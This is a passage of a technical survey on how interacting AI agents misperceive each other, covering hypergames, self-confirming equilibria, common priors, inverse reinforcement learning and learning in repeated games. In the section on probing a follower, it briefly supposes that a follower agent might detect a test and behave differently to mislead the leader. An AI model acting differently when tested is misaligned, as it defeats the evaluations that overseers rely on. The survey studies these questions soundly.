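Sawada and Kijima (2003), in *Hypergame Analysis Of Mediation Mechanisms For Correction Of Misperceptions*, studied a two-player hypergame in which one player misreads the other's perceived game and both would gain if the error disappeared. Direct communication did not correct the error, but communication through a mediator could. Chaib-draa, in *Hypergame Analysis in Multiagent Environments*, had earlier proposed a third party for software agents that misread each other.

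The same question matters when someone causes the error deliberately. *Single-Leader-Multiple-Followers Stackelberg Security Game with Hypergame Framework* (2021) covers both honest mistakes and deception in security games, and uses "cognitive stability" to mean that each player keeps trusting its own view of the game. A deceiver would want this stability, which the deceived party would want to break.

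### Errors about moves that nobody makes

When players move in turn, one of them can be wrong about how another would respond to a move and never find out, because it never makes that move. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines a solution concept that allows for such errors. Each player's strategy must be a best response to its beliefs about the others' play, and these beliefs must be correct about everything that happens in equilibrium but may be wrong about everything else.

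Suppose the agents in the two-agent example take turns, with agent 1 moving first. If agent 1 cooperated, agent 2 would too. But agent 1 believes that agent 2 would defect either way, so it defects, and agent 2 defects in reply, just as agent 1 predicted. Agent 1 could discover its mistake by cooperating once, and it expects to lose only one point by doing so. It would learn much less from this if the agents moved simultaneously, because agent 2 would already have chosen to defect by the time it saw agent 1 cooperate.

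Self-confirming equilibrium does not use what players know about each other's preferences. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) adds that information and shows which errors it removes. In one example, player 1 avoids a move because it believes player 2 would respond with an action that is bad for both of them. If player 1 knows player 2's payoffs, it can see that player 2 would never do this. The same kind of knowledge would remove agent 1's mistake in the turn-taking example.

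This protection has limits. Dekel and colleagues assume that players expect an opponent to act on its known payoffs only until it does something unexpected. After that, the players may decide that they were wrong about what the opponent wants.

Another of their examples has three players. Players 1 and 2 can each either continue or stop, and if one of them stops, player 3 chooses left or right without knowing which of them stopped. Player 1 continues because it expects player 3 to go right, and player 2 continues because it expects player 3 to go left. If they agreed about player 3, one of them would stop. Because both continue, player 3 never moves, and players 1 and 2 never learn which of them is wrong.

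Knowing player 3's payoffs settles the disagreement if player 3's best action is the same whoever stopped. If its best action depends on who stopped, two observers who both know its payoffs can still disagree, because they can differ about whom it would suspect.

It is hard to say in general when players' errors about each other change the outcome of a game. Levine and Fudenberg stated a theorem giving conditions under which self-confirming play would always produce the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, but *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) disproved it with a counterexample.

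### Uncertainty and the common prior

The players in a first-level hypergame are certain about the game, even when they are wrong, whereas players in Harsanyi's alternative, the Bayesian game, know that they are uncertain. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) gives the example of two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. The first firm's price depends on what it thinks the second firm's payoffs are, on what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's payoffs, and so on forever.

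To avoid this regress, Harsanyi gives each player a type, which determines its payoffs and its information about the others. The game begins with an imaginary lottery that assigns the types. Each player learns its own type but not the others', and everyone knows the odds. A player can then work out what each possible type of opponent would believe. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every player does as well as it can on average, given what the other players' types do.

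The odds of the lottery are the common prior, $p$. A player of type $t_i$ gets its beliefs about the others' types, $t_{-i}$, by conditioning the prior on its own type:

$$p_i(t_{-i} \mid t_i) = \frac{p(t_i, t_{-i})}{\sum_{t'_{-i}} p(t_i, t'_{-i})}.$$

Harsanyi calls the players' beliefs consistent if they can all be derived from a single prior in this way. This kind of consistency differs from preference consistency, and it doesn't require any player's beliefs to be correct. Harsanyi also extended the theory to inconsistent beliefs.

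Suppose an agent may be either a cooperator, with the real payoffs of the two-agent example, or an exploiter, which always does better by defecting. If the common prior makes each agent a cooperator with a probability of 10 per cent, independently of the other, two cooperators who meet will both defect, because each thinks the other is too unlikely to cooperate. Their beliefs are consistent, yet each thinks the other is probably an exploiter. If 10 per cent is the true frequency of cooperators, the two were unlucky to misread each other. If most agents are cooperators, the prior is wrong, but the beliefs derived from it are still consistent.

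*Hypergames and Bayesian Games* (Sasaki and Kijima, 2012) shows that any first-level hypergame can be translated into a Bayesian game. The translation gives each player one type for every perceived game, and a player of any type is certain that all the others see the same game. Suppose agent 1 thinks the game is the Prisoner's Dilemma and agent 2 thinks it is Chicken, where the worst outcome for each side is that both stand firm. The translation gives each agent a Prisoner's Dilemma type and a Chicken type.

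Sasaki and Kijima take the single prior to be the true one, which gives probability 1 to the actual mismatch, and so they say that the agents' beliefs in such a translation are not consistent. Harsanyi's formula doesn't require the prior to be true. A prior that gives a 50 per cent chance to both agents seeing the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 50 per cent to both seeing Chicken, produces exactly the beliefs the agents hold. Beliefs can therefore share a common prior even when it gives the actual mismatch a probability of zero.

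The translation preserves hyper Nash equilibria, which correspond to Bayesian Nash equilibria, but no existing Bayesian concept corresponds to stable hyper Nash equilibria. It is also awkward when a player is unaware of an action. The French failed to consider a German attack through the Ardennes, but the translation would represent them as having considered it and judged it terrible for Germany. A player who has never thought of an action may learn much more from seeing it than one who had dismissed it.

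Whether experience corrects the prior depends on what agents can observe. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *Learning to play Bayesian games*, show that if players see everyone's actions and types after each round, the only self-confirming equilibria are Nash equilibria with a common prior. If they see less, they can go on disagreeing about how common each type is. But then they may be wrong about each other's strategies too, because observations that reveal strategies also tend to correct beliefs about types. Analysts therefore need special assumptions to justify a Nash equilibrium model in which agents have learned exactly how others behave but still hold different priors, though Dekel and colleagues don't conclude that everyone shares a prior.

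### Agents from different developers

Common priors are especially doubtful for AI agents built by different developers. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, an online essay, points out that an agent's "beliefs" may be a complicated property of a neural network and that many priors may be reasonable. Evidence may not make the agents' beliefs converge either, since it is difficult to learn another agent's private information by watching it.

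In the essay's example, one agent threatens another, and the target doesn't know whether the threatener is committed to carrying out the threat. Suppose the target loses 10 if it gives in and 40 if the threat is carried out. It should give in if it thinks the chance that the threatener is committed is at least 25 per cent. A committed threatener makes the threat only if it expects the target to give in, so its decision depends on what it thinks the target believes.

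If the threatener thinks the target puts the chance at 40 per cent, but the target actually puts it at 10 per cent, the threatener makes the threat and the target refuses. The threatener then carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. This can't happen if the two share a prior and know that they do. Either both put the chance above the threshold and the target gives in, or both put it below and a committed threatener never makes the threat.

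The essay therefore proposes that developers coordinate. They could build a single agent together, or agree on the designs of all their agents. A less demanding option is to agree on a procedure for setting a common prior in high-stakes encounters. The developers could agree in advance on a measure of how well a probability fits the data that both agents have seen, and have the agents adopt the probability that fits best. Averaging the probabilities the agents report wouldn't work, because the target would have an incentive to understate its own.

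One commenter objects that developers who can coordinate this closely might as well deploy one agent, and that the problem arises only when agents don't know who their partner is. The reply is that developers may have different goals and still want to agree on a few critical features of their agents. Another commenter adds that developers could never agree in advance about every situation their agents might meet.

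The choice of prior also affects who gains. In the example, a prior of either 10 or 40 per cent would prevent the threat from being carried out, but the target pays at 40 per cent and doesn't at 10 per cent. Developers who expect their agents to be on opposite sides of such encounters would want different priors, so they would first have to bargain over the prior. A rule for fitting probabilities to data would make that bargaining easier only if they agreed on the rule before they knew whom it would favour.

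The proposal also assumes that the agents agree about which game they are playing and are uncertain only about particular facts. The essay acknowledges that they may instead model the interaction as different games, as in a hypergame.

### Hypergames in software agents

Few agents use hypergames in practice. Trencsenyi and colleagues started with 380 search results and found 49 studies in which a hypergame influenced, or could influence, how an agent behaves. Of these, 22 are theoretical, 12 report experiments and 15 describe practical applications, a category in which they include realistic simulations. Only three of the 49 formally specify how the agent is built. Nine of the 15 practical applications simplify the theory by leaving out parts such as the full hierarchy of beliefs.

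Cybersecurity is the most active field, and much of its work is about deceiving attackers, for example with decoys. These studies focus more on creating and exploiting wrong models than on checking whether agents understand each other. The review describes misalignment between agents as a largely unexplored use of hypergames, and notes that agents still lack a general formal language for reasoning about them.

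Trencsenyi's *Hypergame Rationalisability* takes a step towards such a language. It describes games as logical rules and uses a solver to list the beliefs that would make sense of the players' behaviour. The solver generates the perceived games that contain the players' actions, then keeps the combinations in which those actions form a weak or strong equilibrium.

For the fall of France, the solver takes the French game and both sides' preferences as given and searches for a German view that explains the attack. In the only one it finds, the Germans expected the French to send their reinforcements north and to consider nothing else. The explanation uses the weak concept because the attack was not a possible move in the French game. The method currently handles only two players and a single round, so it can't yet track how agents revise their models.

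Trencsenyi also applies the method to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where standard theory predicts defection. Each player's ranking of the outcomes may be selfish, altruistic, hostile, or cooperative, and each may attribute any of these attitudes to the other. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a player's perceived game only if the player is altruistic or cooperative and thinks the other is also altruistic or cooperative. That leaves four perceived games for each player and 16 combinations. (Trencsenyi's first-level hypergames allow only four combinations, because he assumes in them that players project their own attitude onto the other.) Both players are right about the other's attitude in only four of the 16, so an observer who sees two agents cooperate can't conclude that they understand each other.

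## What observed behaviour can reveal about preferences

An agent that can't ask what its partner wants, or can't trust the answer, has to infer it from the partner's behaviour. Machine learning researchers call this problem inverse reinforcement learning, because it involves finding the reward function behind a policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning involves finding a policy that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function.

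### From a policy to a set of reward functions

The observer first watches the agent and estimates its policy $\pi$. It then needs a behavioural model $f$, an assumption about the policy $f(R)$ that an agent with reward function $R$ would follow. Finally, it works backwards to the reward functions that would have produced what it saw:

$$\{R : f(R) = \pi\}.$$

This set nearly always has more than one member, because an agent can have different reasons for doing the same thing.

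Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three most common behavioural models. The simplest is optimality, which assumes that the agent always takes a best action. Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes but makes costly ones rarer:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The temperature $\beta$ controls how closely the agent's choices follow these values (despite the name, a higher $\beta$ means less randomness). In the remaining model, maximal causal entropy, the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus, weighted by $\alpha$, for keeping its choices random. Such an agent may prefer a road to several fairly good destinations over a road to a single, slightly better one.

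Optimal behaviour leaves the most ambiguity about an agent's preferences. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that always chooses option $a$ over options $b$ and $c$. Its behaviour does not reveal how it ranks $b$ and $c$. Skalse and Abate prove that optimal behaviour is guaranteed to reveal the ranking of all policies only in a task with one state and two actions.

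The agent's mistakes help reveal its preferences. If it sometimes fails to choose $a$, and then takes $b$ more often than $c$, it probably prefers $b$ to $c$. Under either of the noisy models, two reward functions produce the same behaviour only if they differ by potential shaping and S'-redistribution, neither of which changes how a reward function ranks policies. An observer with the right noisy model and enough data will therefore learn a reward function that ranks every policy correctly.

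This guarantee holds only in the environment where the observer watched the agent. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, describe an agent on a slippery grid that may slide diagonally when it tries to go right. As with the earlier requests for help, two reward functions that give trying to go right the same average reward produce the same behaviour. If the floor stops being slippery, one may reward going right while the other penalises it.

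### When the observer's assumptions are wrong

Real agents won't fit any of these models exactly, so Skalse and Abate ask which mistakes in the behavioural model still let the observer infer a reward function that ranks policies correctly. For Boltzmann rationality the only harmless mistake is a wrong value of $\beta$, and for maximal causal entropy it is a wrong value of $\alpha$.

A single choice shows why. Suppose a Boltzmann agent chooses $x$ with probability 0.88 and $y$ with probability 0.12. The model then implies that

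$$\beta\,(u(x) - u(y)) = \ln\frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx 2.$$

An observer who assumes that $\beta$ is 1 infers that $x$ is worth 2 more than $y$. One who assumes that it is 2 infers a difference of 1, and one who assumes that it is 0.5 infers a difference of 4. All three conclude that the agent prefers $x$. With more options, a wrong positive temperature would stretch or shrink all the differences by the same factor, so the observer would also rank gambles correctly.

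An observer who assumes optimality and sees the agent take both actions would wrongly conclude that it is indifferent between $x$ and $y$, because an optimal agent takes both only if both are best. Skalse and Abate show that the optimality model tolerates no mistakes. The Boltzmann model tolerates many if the observer only needs to find the agent's optimal policies. It is then enough that the agent takes every action sometimes and its best actions most often.

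Mistakes about how much the agent discounts the future are more dangerous. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can have a reward of 7 now or a reward of 10 in five steps. The later reward is worth $10 \times 0.9^5 \approx 5.9$ to the agent now, so it takes the 7. An observer who assumes that the agent doesn't discount will wrongly conclude that it values the smaller reward more. If the agent could later take either reward immediately, the observer would predict the wrong choice. Watching for longer wouldn't correct the mistake. If the agent were Boltzmann-rational with a $\beta$ of 1, it would take the 7 about 75 per cent of the time, and the observer's estimate would settle on the smaller reward being worth 1.1 more, when it is really worth 3 less.

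A smaller error in the assumed discount factor distorts the inference less in this example. An observer who assumed a discount factor of 0.95 and knew that the immediate reward was worth 7 would infer from an optimal agent's choice that the delayed reward was worth at most about 9. That limit is too low, but the observer could still rank the two rewards correctly.

Skalse and Abate prove, however, that any error about the discount factor, no matter how small, is unsafe for some reward functions. Suppose two agents, each with a discount factor of 0.9, can go straight to a destination or take a detour. Their reward functions are the same, except that the second agent gets 900 more for starting the detour and 1,000 less for the step after it. Discounting reduces the 1,000 to 900, so the two changes cancel and the agents behave identically. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.91, the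 changes instead add up to $900 - 0.91 \times 1000 = -10$. By the observer's calculation, the detour might then be 5 better than the direct route under the first agent's reward function and 5 worse under the second's. But because the agents behave identically, the observer attributes the same reward function to both and must be wrong about at least one of them.

Similar changes can produce two reward functions that rank all policies in opposite orders while leaving the agents' behaviour identical. Their STARC distance is 1, the maximum, so any reward function the observer infers must be at least 0.5 from one of them. Almost any two reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so in the worst case the observer's inference is no better than a guess.

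The proof concerns worst cases, though, and the detour example needs rewards in the hundreds to hide a difference of 5. An observer who could rule out such extreme reward functions might do much better. Skalse and Abate suggest looking for restrictions of this kind, but warn that they must not exclude the true reward function.

They prove the same result for mistakes about the transition function. Their theorems cover a single agent, but the problem seems worse with several, because an action's outcome then depends on what the others do. In the two-agent example, each agent prefers mutual cooperation but will defect if it expects the other to. If an observer sees agent 2 defect and wrongly thinks that agent 2 expected cooperation, the observer will conclude that agent 2 would rather exploit a cooperator than cooperate. This is the same false belief that leads to mutual defection in that example.

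Even with the right model, an observer that slightly misestimates the policy can get the preferences backwards. A Boltzmann agent choosing between $x$ and $y$ prefers $x$ if it chooses $x$ 51 per cent of the time, but prefers $y$ if it chooses $x$ 49 per cent of the time. This matters little if the agent is nearly indifferent between everything. But requiring reward functions to be large doesn't remove the problem, because most of a large reward function may consist of shaping terms that don't affect behaviour.

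### Preferences and irrationality

So far the observer has assumed that the agent is at least trying to get what it wants. If $\beta$ were −1, the agent would choose worse options more often than better ones. An observer who assumed $\beta = -1$ would infer from the probabilities 0.88 and 0.12 that $y$ is worth 2 more than $x$, and its model would fit the data perfectly.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made a general argument of this kind in 2018. Let $p$ be a planner, meaning a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, and let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward function what $p$ would do with its opposite. Then

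$$(-p)(-R) = p(R).$$

An agent that competently pursues a reward function $R$ behaves exactly like one that pursues $-R$ as badly as possible. The two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation, so more observation can't distinguish them. Preferring the simpler description doesn't help either, because they differ only by two minus signs and are almost equally simple. Skalse and Abate report more generally that a learner that infers both the reward function and the planner from the same data, and prefers the simplest combination, will always face degenerate solutions like this one.

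*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (Armstrong, 2019) answers a commenter, Veedrac, who accepts that simplicity can't separate the two formal descriptions but doubts that this extends to physical people. Veedrac suggests that a person who competently seeks good outcomes may really be simpler than one who incompetently seeks bad ones. Armstrong replies that an agent's preferences are an interpretation of it, not a fact about the world. People find one interpretation natural because they evolved a capacity for empathy and can use their own minds to model others. For an observer without that capacity, the interpretation people find natural is the more complicated one. Armstrong thinks such an observer could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, presumably by counting everything they do as something they wanted.

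Whether or not Armstrong is right that preferences are interpretations, an observer can get around the problem by using information other than behaviour. In the example, assuming that $\beta$ is positive excludes the reversed solution. This assumption is usually easier to justify for a software agent than for a person, because the agent's developers know how they trained it and can often inspect its code. An outside agent that interacts with it may know much less than the developers do.

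Different data can resolve other ambiguities. In the discounting example, an observer could offer both rewards immediately, see the agent take the 10, and then use the delayed choice to estimate the discount factor. Skalse and Abate mention work by Cao and colleagues that reduces ambiguity by combining observations from several environments. Combining observations still wouldn't distinguish $(p, R)$ from $(-p, -R)$, which produce the same behaviour in every environment, so the observer would also need some assumption about the planner.

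### Inferring preferences from an equilibrium

When several agents interact, an observer often assumes that their behaviour forms a Nash equilibrium. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) defines the feasible reward set as all combinations of reward functions, one for each agent, that would make the observed policies an equilibrium.

This set can be very large. An observer that sees mutual cooperation in the two-agent example learns only that neither agent would gain by defecting alone. That settles each agent's preference in only one of the six pairs of outcomes. Freihaut and Ramponi give the example of a Stag Hunt, a game of the same type. One set of payoffs that fits mutual cooperation makes cooperation dominant, which removes the other equilibrium, while another adds equilibria that the real game doesn't have.

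Mutual defection is no more informative, since it fits the agents' mistaken models of each other as well as their real payoffs.

A game with several equilibria creates an ambiguity that doesn't arise with a single agent. A single agent's optimal policies are all worth the same to it, but equilibria can differ in value. In the example, mutual cooperation is worth 4 to each agent and mutual defection only 2. Two pairs of agents with identical preferences can therefore behave very differently, and an observer might mistake this for a difference in what they want. Someone who infers payoffs from one equilibrium and uses them to choose a policy may also end up at another equilibrium of the inferred game that has poor payoffs in the real game.

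Freihaut and Ramponi consider narrowing the set to reward functions that preserve every equilibrium of the real game, but acknowledge that this is impractical because finding even one equilibrium is intractable in general. It would also leave important preferences undetermined. In the two-agent example, knowing every equilibrium wouldn't reveal whether the agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, because neither agent can switch between those outcomes on its own.

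The ambiguity is milder in a team whose agents all share one reward function. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that if the agents' joint policy is optimal for that function, the feasible set of reward functions has the same form as it does for a single agent. This result does not apply when the agents' objectives may differ.

### Assumptions that narrow the set

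Freihaut and Ramponi mainly propose assuming that the agents choose with some randomness, much as a Boltzmann agent does. If the choices are random enough, the game has a single equilibrium. They treat uniqueness as a general property, but in the two-agent example it holds only when $\beta$ is at most 2. Above that value there are three equilibria, as there are without randomness.

A unique equilibrium may also reveal very little about preferences. When $\beta$ is below 2, both agents in the example cooperate half the time, but two agents indifferent between all outcomes would do the same. In general, an agent's choice probabilities reveal only each action's average payoff, weighted by how often the other agents choose theirs, and only up to a constant.

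Freihaut and Ramponi add two assumptions to recover the reward function itself. The game must be zero-sum, so that one player's gain is the other's loss, and each reward must be the sum of a part that depends on one player's action and a part that depends on the other's. The reward function is then identifiable up to a constant. These are strong restrictions. In a single-round game with rewards of this kind, a player's best action never depends on what the other does.

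Other researchers look for conditions under which the data determine the rewards. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives conditions under which the equations linking choices to rewards have a unique solution, and computes the whole feasible set when they don't. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) infers the reward function and the players' level of rationality together. It requires enough independent equations and a fixed scale for the rewards, since doubling the rewards has the same effect on choices as making the players more rational. It also requires the players to favour some actions over others, which rules out a case like the one in which both agents cooperate half the time. The method assumes that players favour actions that are better for them, so it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann.

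Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, prefer to estimate the entire feasible set and leave the choice among its members for later. They show that even this is impossible in general if the players are in an exact equilibrium. An action that a player never uses may be worse than the ones it uses, but if the player uses it even once in a million rounds, it must be exactly as good as the others. The feasible set therefore changes abruptly with a difference in behaviour that no fixed number of observations can reliably detect.

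The problem becomes solvable if every action that a player uses has some minimum probability, $\pi_{\min}$. To estimate the set to within $\epsilon$, with a probability of error of at most $\delta$, an observer of a game with $n$ actions per player then needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\left(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\right)} + \frac{n + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

rounds. The first term is the cost of finding out which actions the players use. For example, an observer needs about 3,000 rounds to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an action that a player takes once in a thousand. The second term is the cost of estimating how often they use them. Barbara and colleagues also show that the set is learnable if the players are only approximately in equilibrium, though it takes more data the closer they are to an exact one.

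In games with many steps, Freihaut and Ramponi measure error by how much any agent could gain in the real game by abandoning the policy the observer recovered for it. When agents play without randomising, the upper bound on the number of samples their method needs to keep this gain below $\epsilon$ is proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ and to the number of combinations of actions. Four agents with five actions each have 625 combinations, and eight have 390,625. If the agents randomise, the bound also grows with the fourth power of $1/\Delta_{\min}$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest action, so halving that probability multiplies the bound by 16. These bounds are for one method, and a better one might need less data.

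*MA-UITD* (2026) infers rewards from recorded behaviour, without further interaction. It looks for one representative set of rewards compatible with that behaviour, rather than the true reward functions. This set may be enough to describe how the agents behave, but it can't establish that an agent's model of its partner is correct.

### Learning more by acting differently

An agent that takes part in a game, unlike an outside observer, can change its own behaviour and see how its partner responds. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader that commits to a policy and a follower that responds to it with some randomness. The paper proves that in some games a leader that sticks to one policy can't guarantee a good result, however long it watches the follower.

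The two-agent example shows how this can happen. Suppose agent 1 is the leader and agent 2 is a Boltzmann agent with $\beta = 1$. The table shows how often agent 2 cooperates and how often it would cooperate if it had the payoffs that agent 1 mistakenly attributes to it.

| Agent 1's policy | Agent 2 really cooperates | Agent 1's model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 27% | 27% |
| Cooperate half the time | 50% | 27% |
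| Always cooperate | 73% | 27% |

If agent 1 always defects, its model predicts agent 2's behaviour perfectly, so no amount of data will reveal that the model is wrong. Any other policy would reveal the error after enough rounds.

Bergerault and colleagues give the leader an algorithm for choosing informative policies. After $K$ rounds, the leader's loss compared with the best policy is proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the loss takes about four times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on that rate in the hardest games. The result assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the follower responds to each policy according to that reward. A follower that detected the test might behave differently to mislead the leader.

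Probing can reveal enough to predict all of the follower's responses without revealing its full preferences. Suppose the follower, agent 2, received an extra reward of 5 whenever agent 1 defected, whatever agent 2 did. It would respond to every policy as before, but it would now want agent 1 to defect. Without further assumptions about the reward function, agent 1 can't detect this by changing its own policy. It would have to give agent 2 some influence over what agent 1 does, for example by offering a deal. A partner model can therefore predict every response in a game and still fail the test of preference consistency.

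### Comparisons as well as behaviour

Asking for comparisons can reveal rankings that behaviour does not determine. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use comparisons to learn what values such as efficiency and sustainability mean in a particular setting, and behaviour to learn how much weight each agent gives them.

In the paper's running example, a driver chooses between a short route through a city and a longer one on a highway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability gives the city route a total of $2(-1.8) - 2.0 = -5.6$ and the highway $2(-2.1) - 1.2 = -5.4$. The driver therefore takes the highway, even though it scores worse on efficiency, the value the driver cares about most.

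The method learns the scores from experts' ratings of how strongly one route is better than another on each value. The city route would be rated about 0.57 against the highway on efficiency, where 0.5 means the two are equal. The size of the rating matters because the weights trade one value off against another. If the experts said only which route was better, there would be no way to tell whether a small loss of efficiency outweighed a large gain in sustainability. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that exact ratings recover the scores of the compared routes up to a constant if a chain of comparisons links them all. If the scores are a weighted sum of $p$ known features, comparisons among $p + 1$ well-chosen routes can be enough to recover them for every route.

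The method then infers the weights from the driver's choices, using a form of the maximum entropy model. This is much less to infer than a whole reward function. If the weights add to 1 and the driver chooses optimally, taking the highway shows that the weight on efficiency is at most about 0.73, and choices between other routes would narrow the range further. But this step still relies on a behavioural model, so a wrong assumption about how the driver chooses can distort the inferred weights.

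Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, one of firefighters who balance professional practice against saving as many people as possible, and one of drivers on part of Shanghai's road network. In both, they assume that the agents share an understanding of each value and differ only in how much weight they give it. They note that this isn't always true, since one agent may understand fairness as balanced give and take, and another as an equal division of work. If two such agents gave fairness the same weight, an observer who used one meaning for both could wrongly conclude that one of them cared less about it.

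## Whether agents that learn about each other come to predict each other

An observer that infers rewards from behaviour usually assumes that the agent it watches follows a fixed policy. This assumption fails when two agents learn about each other. When agent 1 learns something about agent 2, it changes its own behaviour. Agent 2 then learns about this change and changes its behaviour too, so what agent 1 learned may no longer be true.

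In the game matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails at the same time. Agent 1 wins if the coins match, and agent 2 wins if they differ. If agent 2 has been alternating and is due to show tails, agent 1 will want to show tails too. But if agent 2 can predict agent 1's choice, it will show heads, and agent 1's prediction will be wrong.

Standard reinforcement learning trains an agent to repeat actions that worked in the past. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues argue in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) that this works poorly when the other agents are learning too, and that an agent should act on predictions of how they will change. One way is to learn a partner's whole strategy, the rule that gives the probability of each action after every possible history of play. This rule includes how the partner reacts to what it learns, so it can stay the same while the partner's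 behaviour changes.

### When learning leads to correct predictions

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that agents that learn about each other can come to predict each other. The agents play the same game infinitely many times and see all of each other's actions. Each agent knows its own payoffs but not the others'. It starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and maximises its expected payoff, giving later rounds less weight.

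The crucial assumption is that each prior contains a grain of truth, which means that it gives some positive probability to the strategies the others really use. If agent 1's prior gives probability $w$ to agent 2's real strategy, then it gives any sequence $h$ of agent 2's actions at least $w$ times its real probability:

$$P_1(h) \ge w\,P(h), \qquad w > 0.$$

This limits how often agent 1 can be badly wrong. Suppose $w$ is one in a thousand and agent 2 always cooperates. The product of the probabilities that agent 1 gives to cooperation in each round can then never fall below 0.001. Since $0.9^{66}$ is less than 0.001, agent 1 can put the chance of cooperation at 90 per cent or less in at most 65 rounds.

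Kalai and Lehrer conclude that for any $\epsilon > 0$, the agents will eventually predict each other almost correctly and play almost as they would in an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no agent could gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing its strategy. Each agent already plays its best response to its predictions, so once these are nearly right, its play is also close to a best response to what the others actually do.

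*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) takes a small example from Kalai and Lehrer, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent believes that the other will either cooperate forever or cooperate until some round and then defect, but will defect forever once anyone else has. An agent that is fairly sure its partner will defect in round 20 may do best to defect in round 19. That strategy is of the same kind, so the partner already considers it possible.

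### Correct predictions with the wrong preferences

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agents understand each other's preferences. Wyeth and colleagues point out that knowing the others' payoffs wouldn't help these agents, because they don't assume that the others act optimally.

Suppose both agents in the earlier two-agent example, who like mutual cooperation best, are nearly certain that the other will always defect, and so always defect themselves. Both priors contain a grain of truth, both agents predict correctly from the first round, and mutual defection is an equilibrium, so the theorem's conclusions hold. Yet each agent may still believe that the other would rather exploit a cooperator than cooperate. As in a self-confirming equilibrium, neither agent gets the evidence that would correct this belief, because neither ever cooperates.

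However, preferences can matter through the prior. A designer might use a model of the partner's preferences to build an agent's prior, giving positive probability only to strategies that make sense under those preferences. If the model wrongly implies that the partner would never cooperate, the prior rules out every strategy that does. The agent's prior then has no grain of truth if the partner is a cooperator, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the agent should believe after it sees cooperation. The designer could avoid this by giving a little probability to strategies that make no sense under the modelled preferences, provided that the partner's real strategy is among them.

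### Why a grain of truth is hard to guarantee

An agent can't ensure accurate predictions by preparing for every possible strategy. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, shows that every prediction method fails to predict some strategy. Suppose the partner can go left or right. The partner goes left whenever the method gives left a probability of at most one half, and goes right otherwise. The method then never gives the partner's actual move a probability above one half, however much data it has.

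The prior must therefore leave out some strategies, and these may be the ones that the agents have reason to use. Suppose that in matching pennies each agent is certain that the other shows heads with some fixed probability, and tries to estimate it. If agent 1 estimates 55 per cent, its best response is to show heads. If its estimate later falls to 49 per cent, it switches to tails. Agent 1 therefore doesn't show heads with a fixed probability, although agent 2 is certain that it does, and agent 1 is wrong about agent 2 in the same way. Each agent's estimate may settle near 50 per cent, but in every round the other's actual probability of showing heads is either 0 or 100 per cent.

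This is the grain of truth problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, describes it in its announcement *New paper* (2016). If an agent considers a long list of strategies that it and its opponent might use, the opponent's best strategy is usually not on the list. Adding it changes which strategy is best, and the new best strategy is missing too, so the list can't be completed.

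Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proves that the problem extends beyond simple beliefs like these. In many games, no beliefs can satisfy three conditions on the set of strategies that each agent considers possible for the other. The first is learnability, which means that the agents would come to predict each other whenever they both used strategies from these sets. The second is consistency, which means that the sets also contain a best response for each agent, so that an agent that optimises can do something its partner considered possible. The third is diversity, which means that if the sets include a strategy, they also include trivial variations of it for both agents, such as the same rule with heads and tails swapped. Without diversity, the sets could contain just one equilibrium, and the agents would have nothing to learn.

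The proof pairs each strategy with what Nachbar calls an "evil twin". Suppose agent 1 uses a deterministic strategy $s$ in matching pennies. The twin is a strategy for agent 2 that follows the same rule as $s$ but always shows the opposite side, so agent 1 would lose every round. Diversity means that agent 1 considers the twin possible, and learnability means that agent 1 would come to predict it. Agent 1 would then see that it was about to lose and abandon $s$. So $s$ can't be a best response to agent 1's beliefs, and the same argument applies to every other deterministic strategy in the set.

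Randomising doesn't help. A random strategy is optimal only if the deterministic strategies it mixes are also optimal, and Nachbar's diversity condition ensures that the set contains at least one of them. Letting the agents accept strategies that are only slightly worse than the best doesn't help either.

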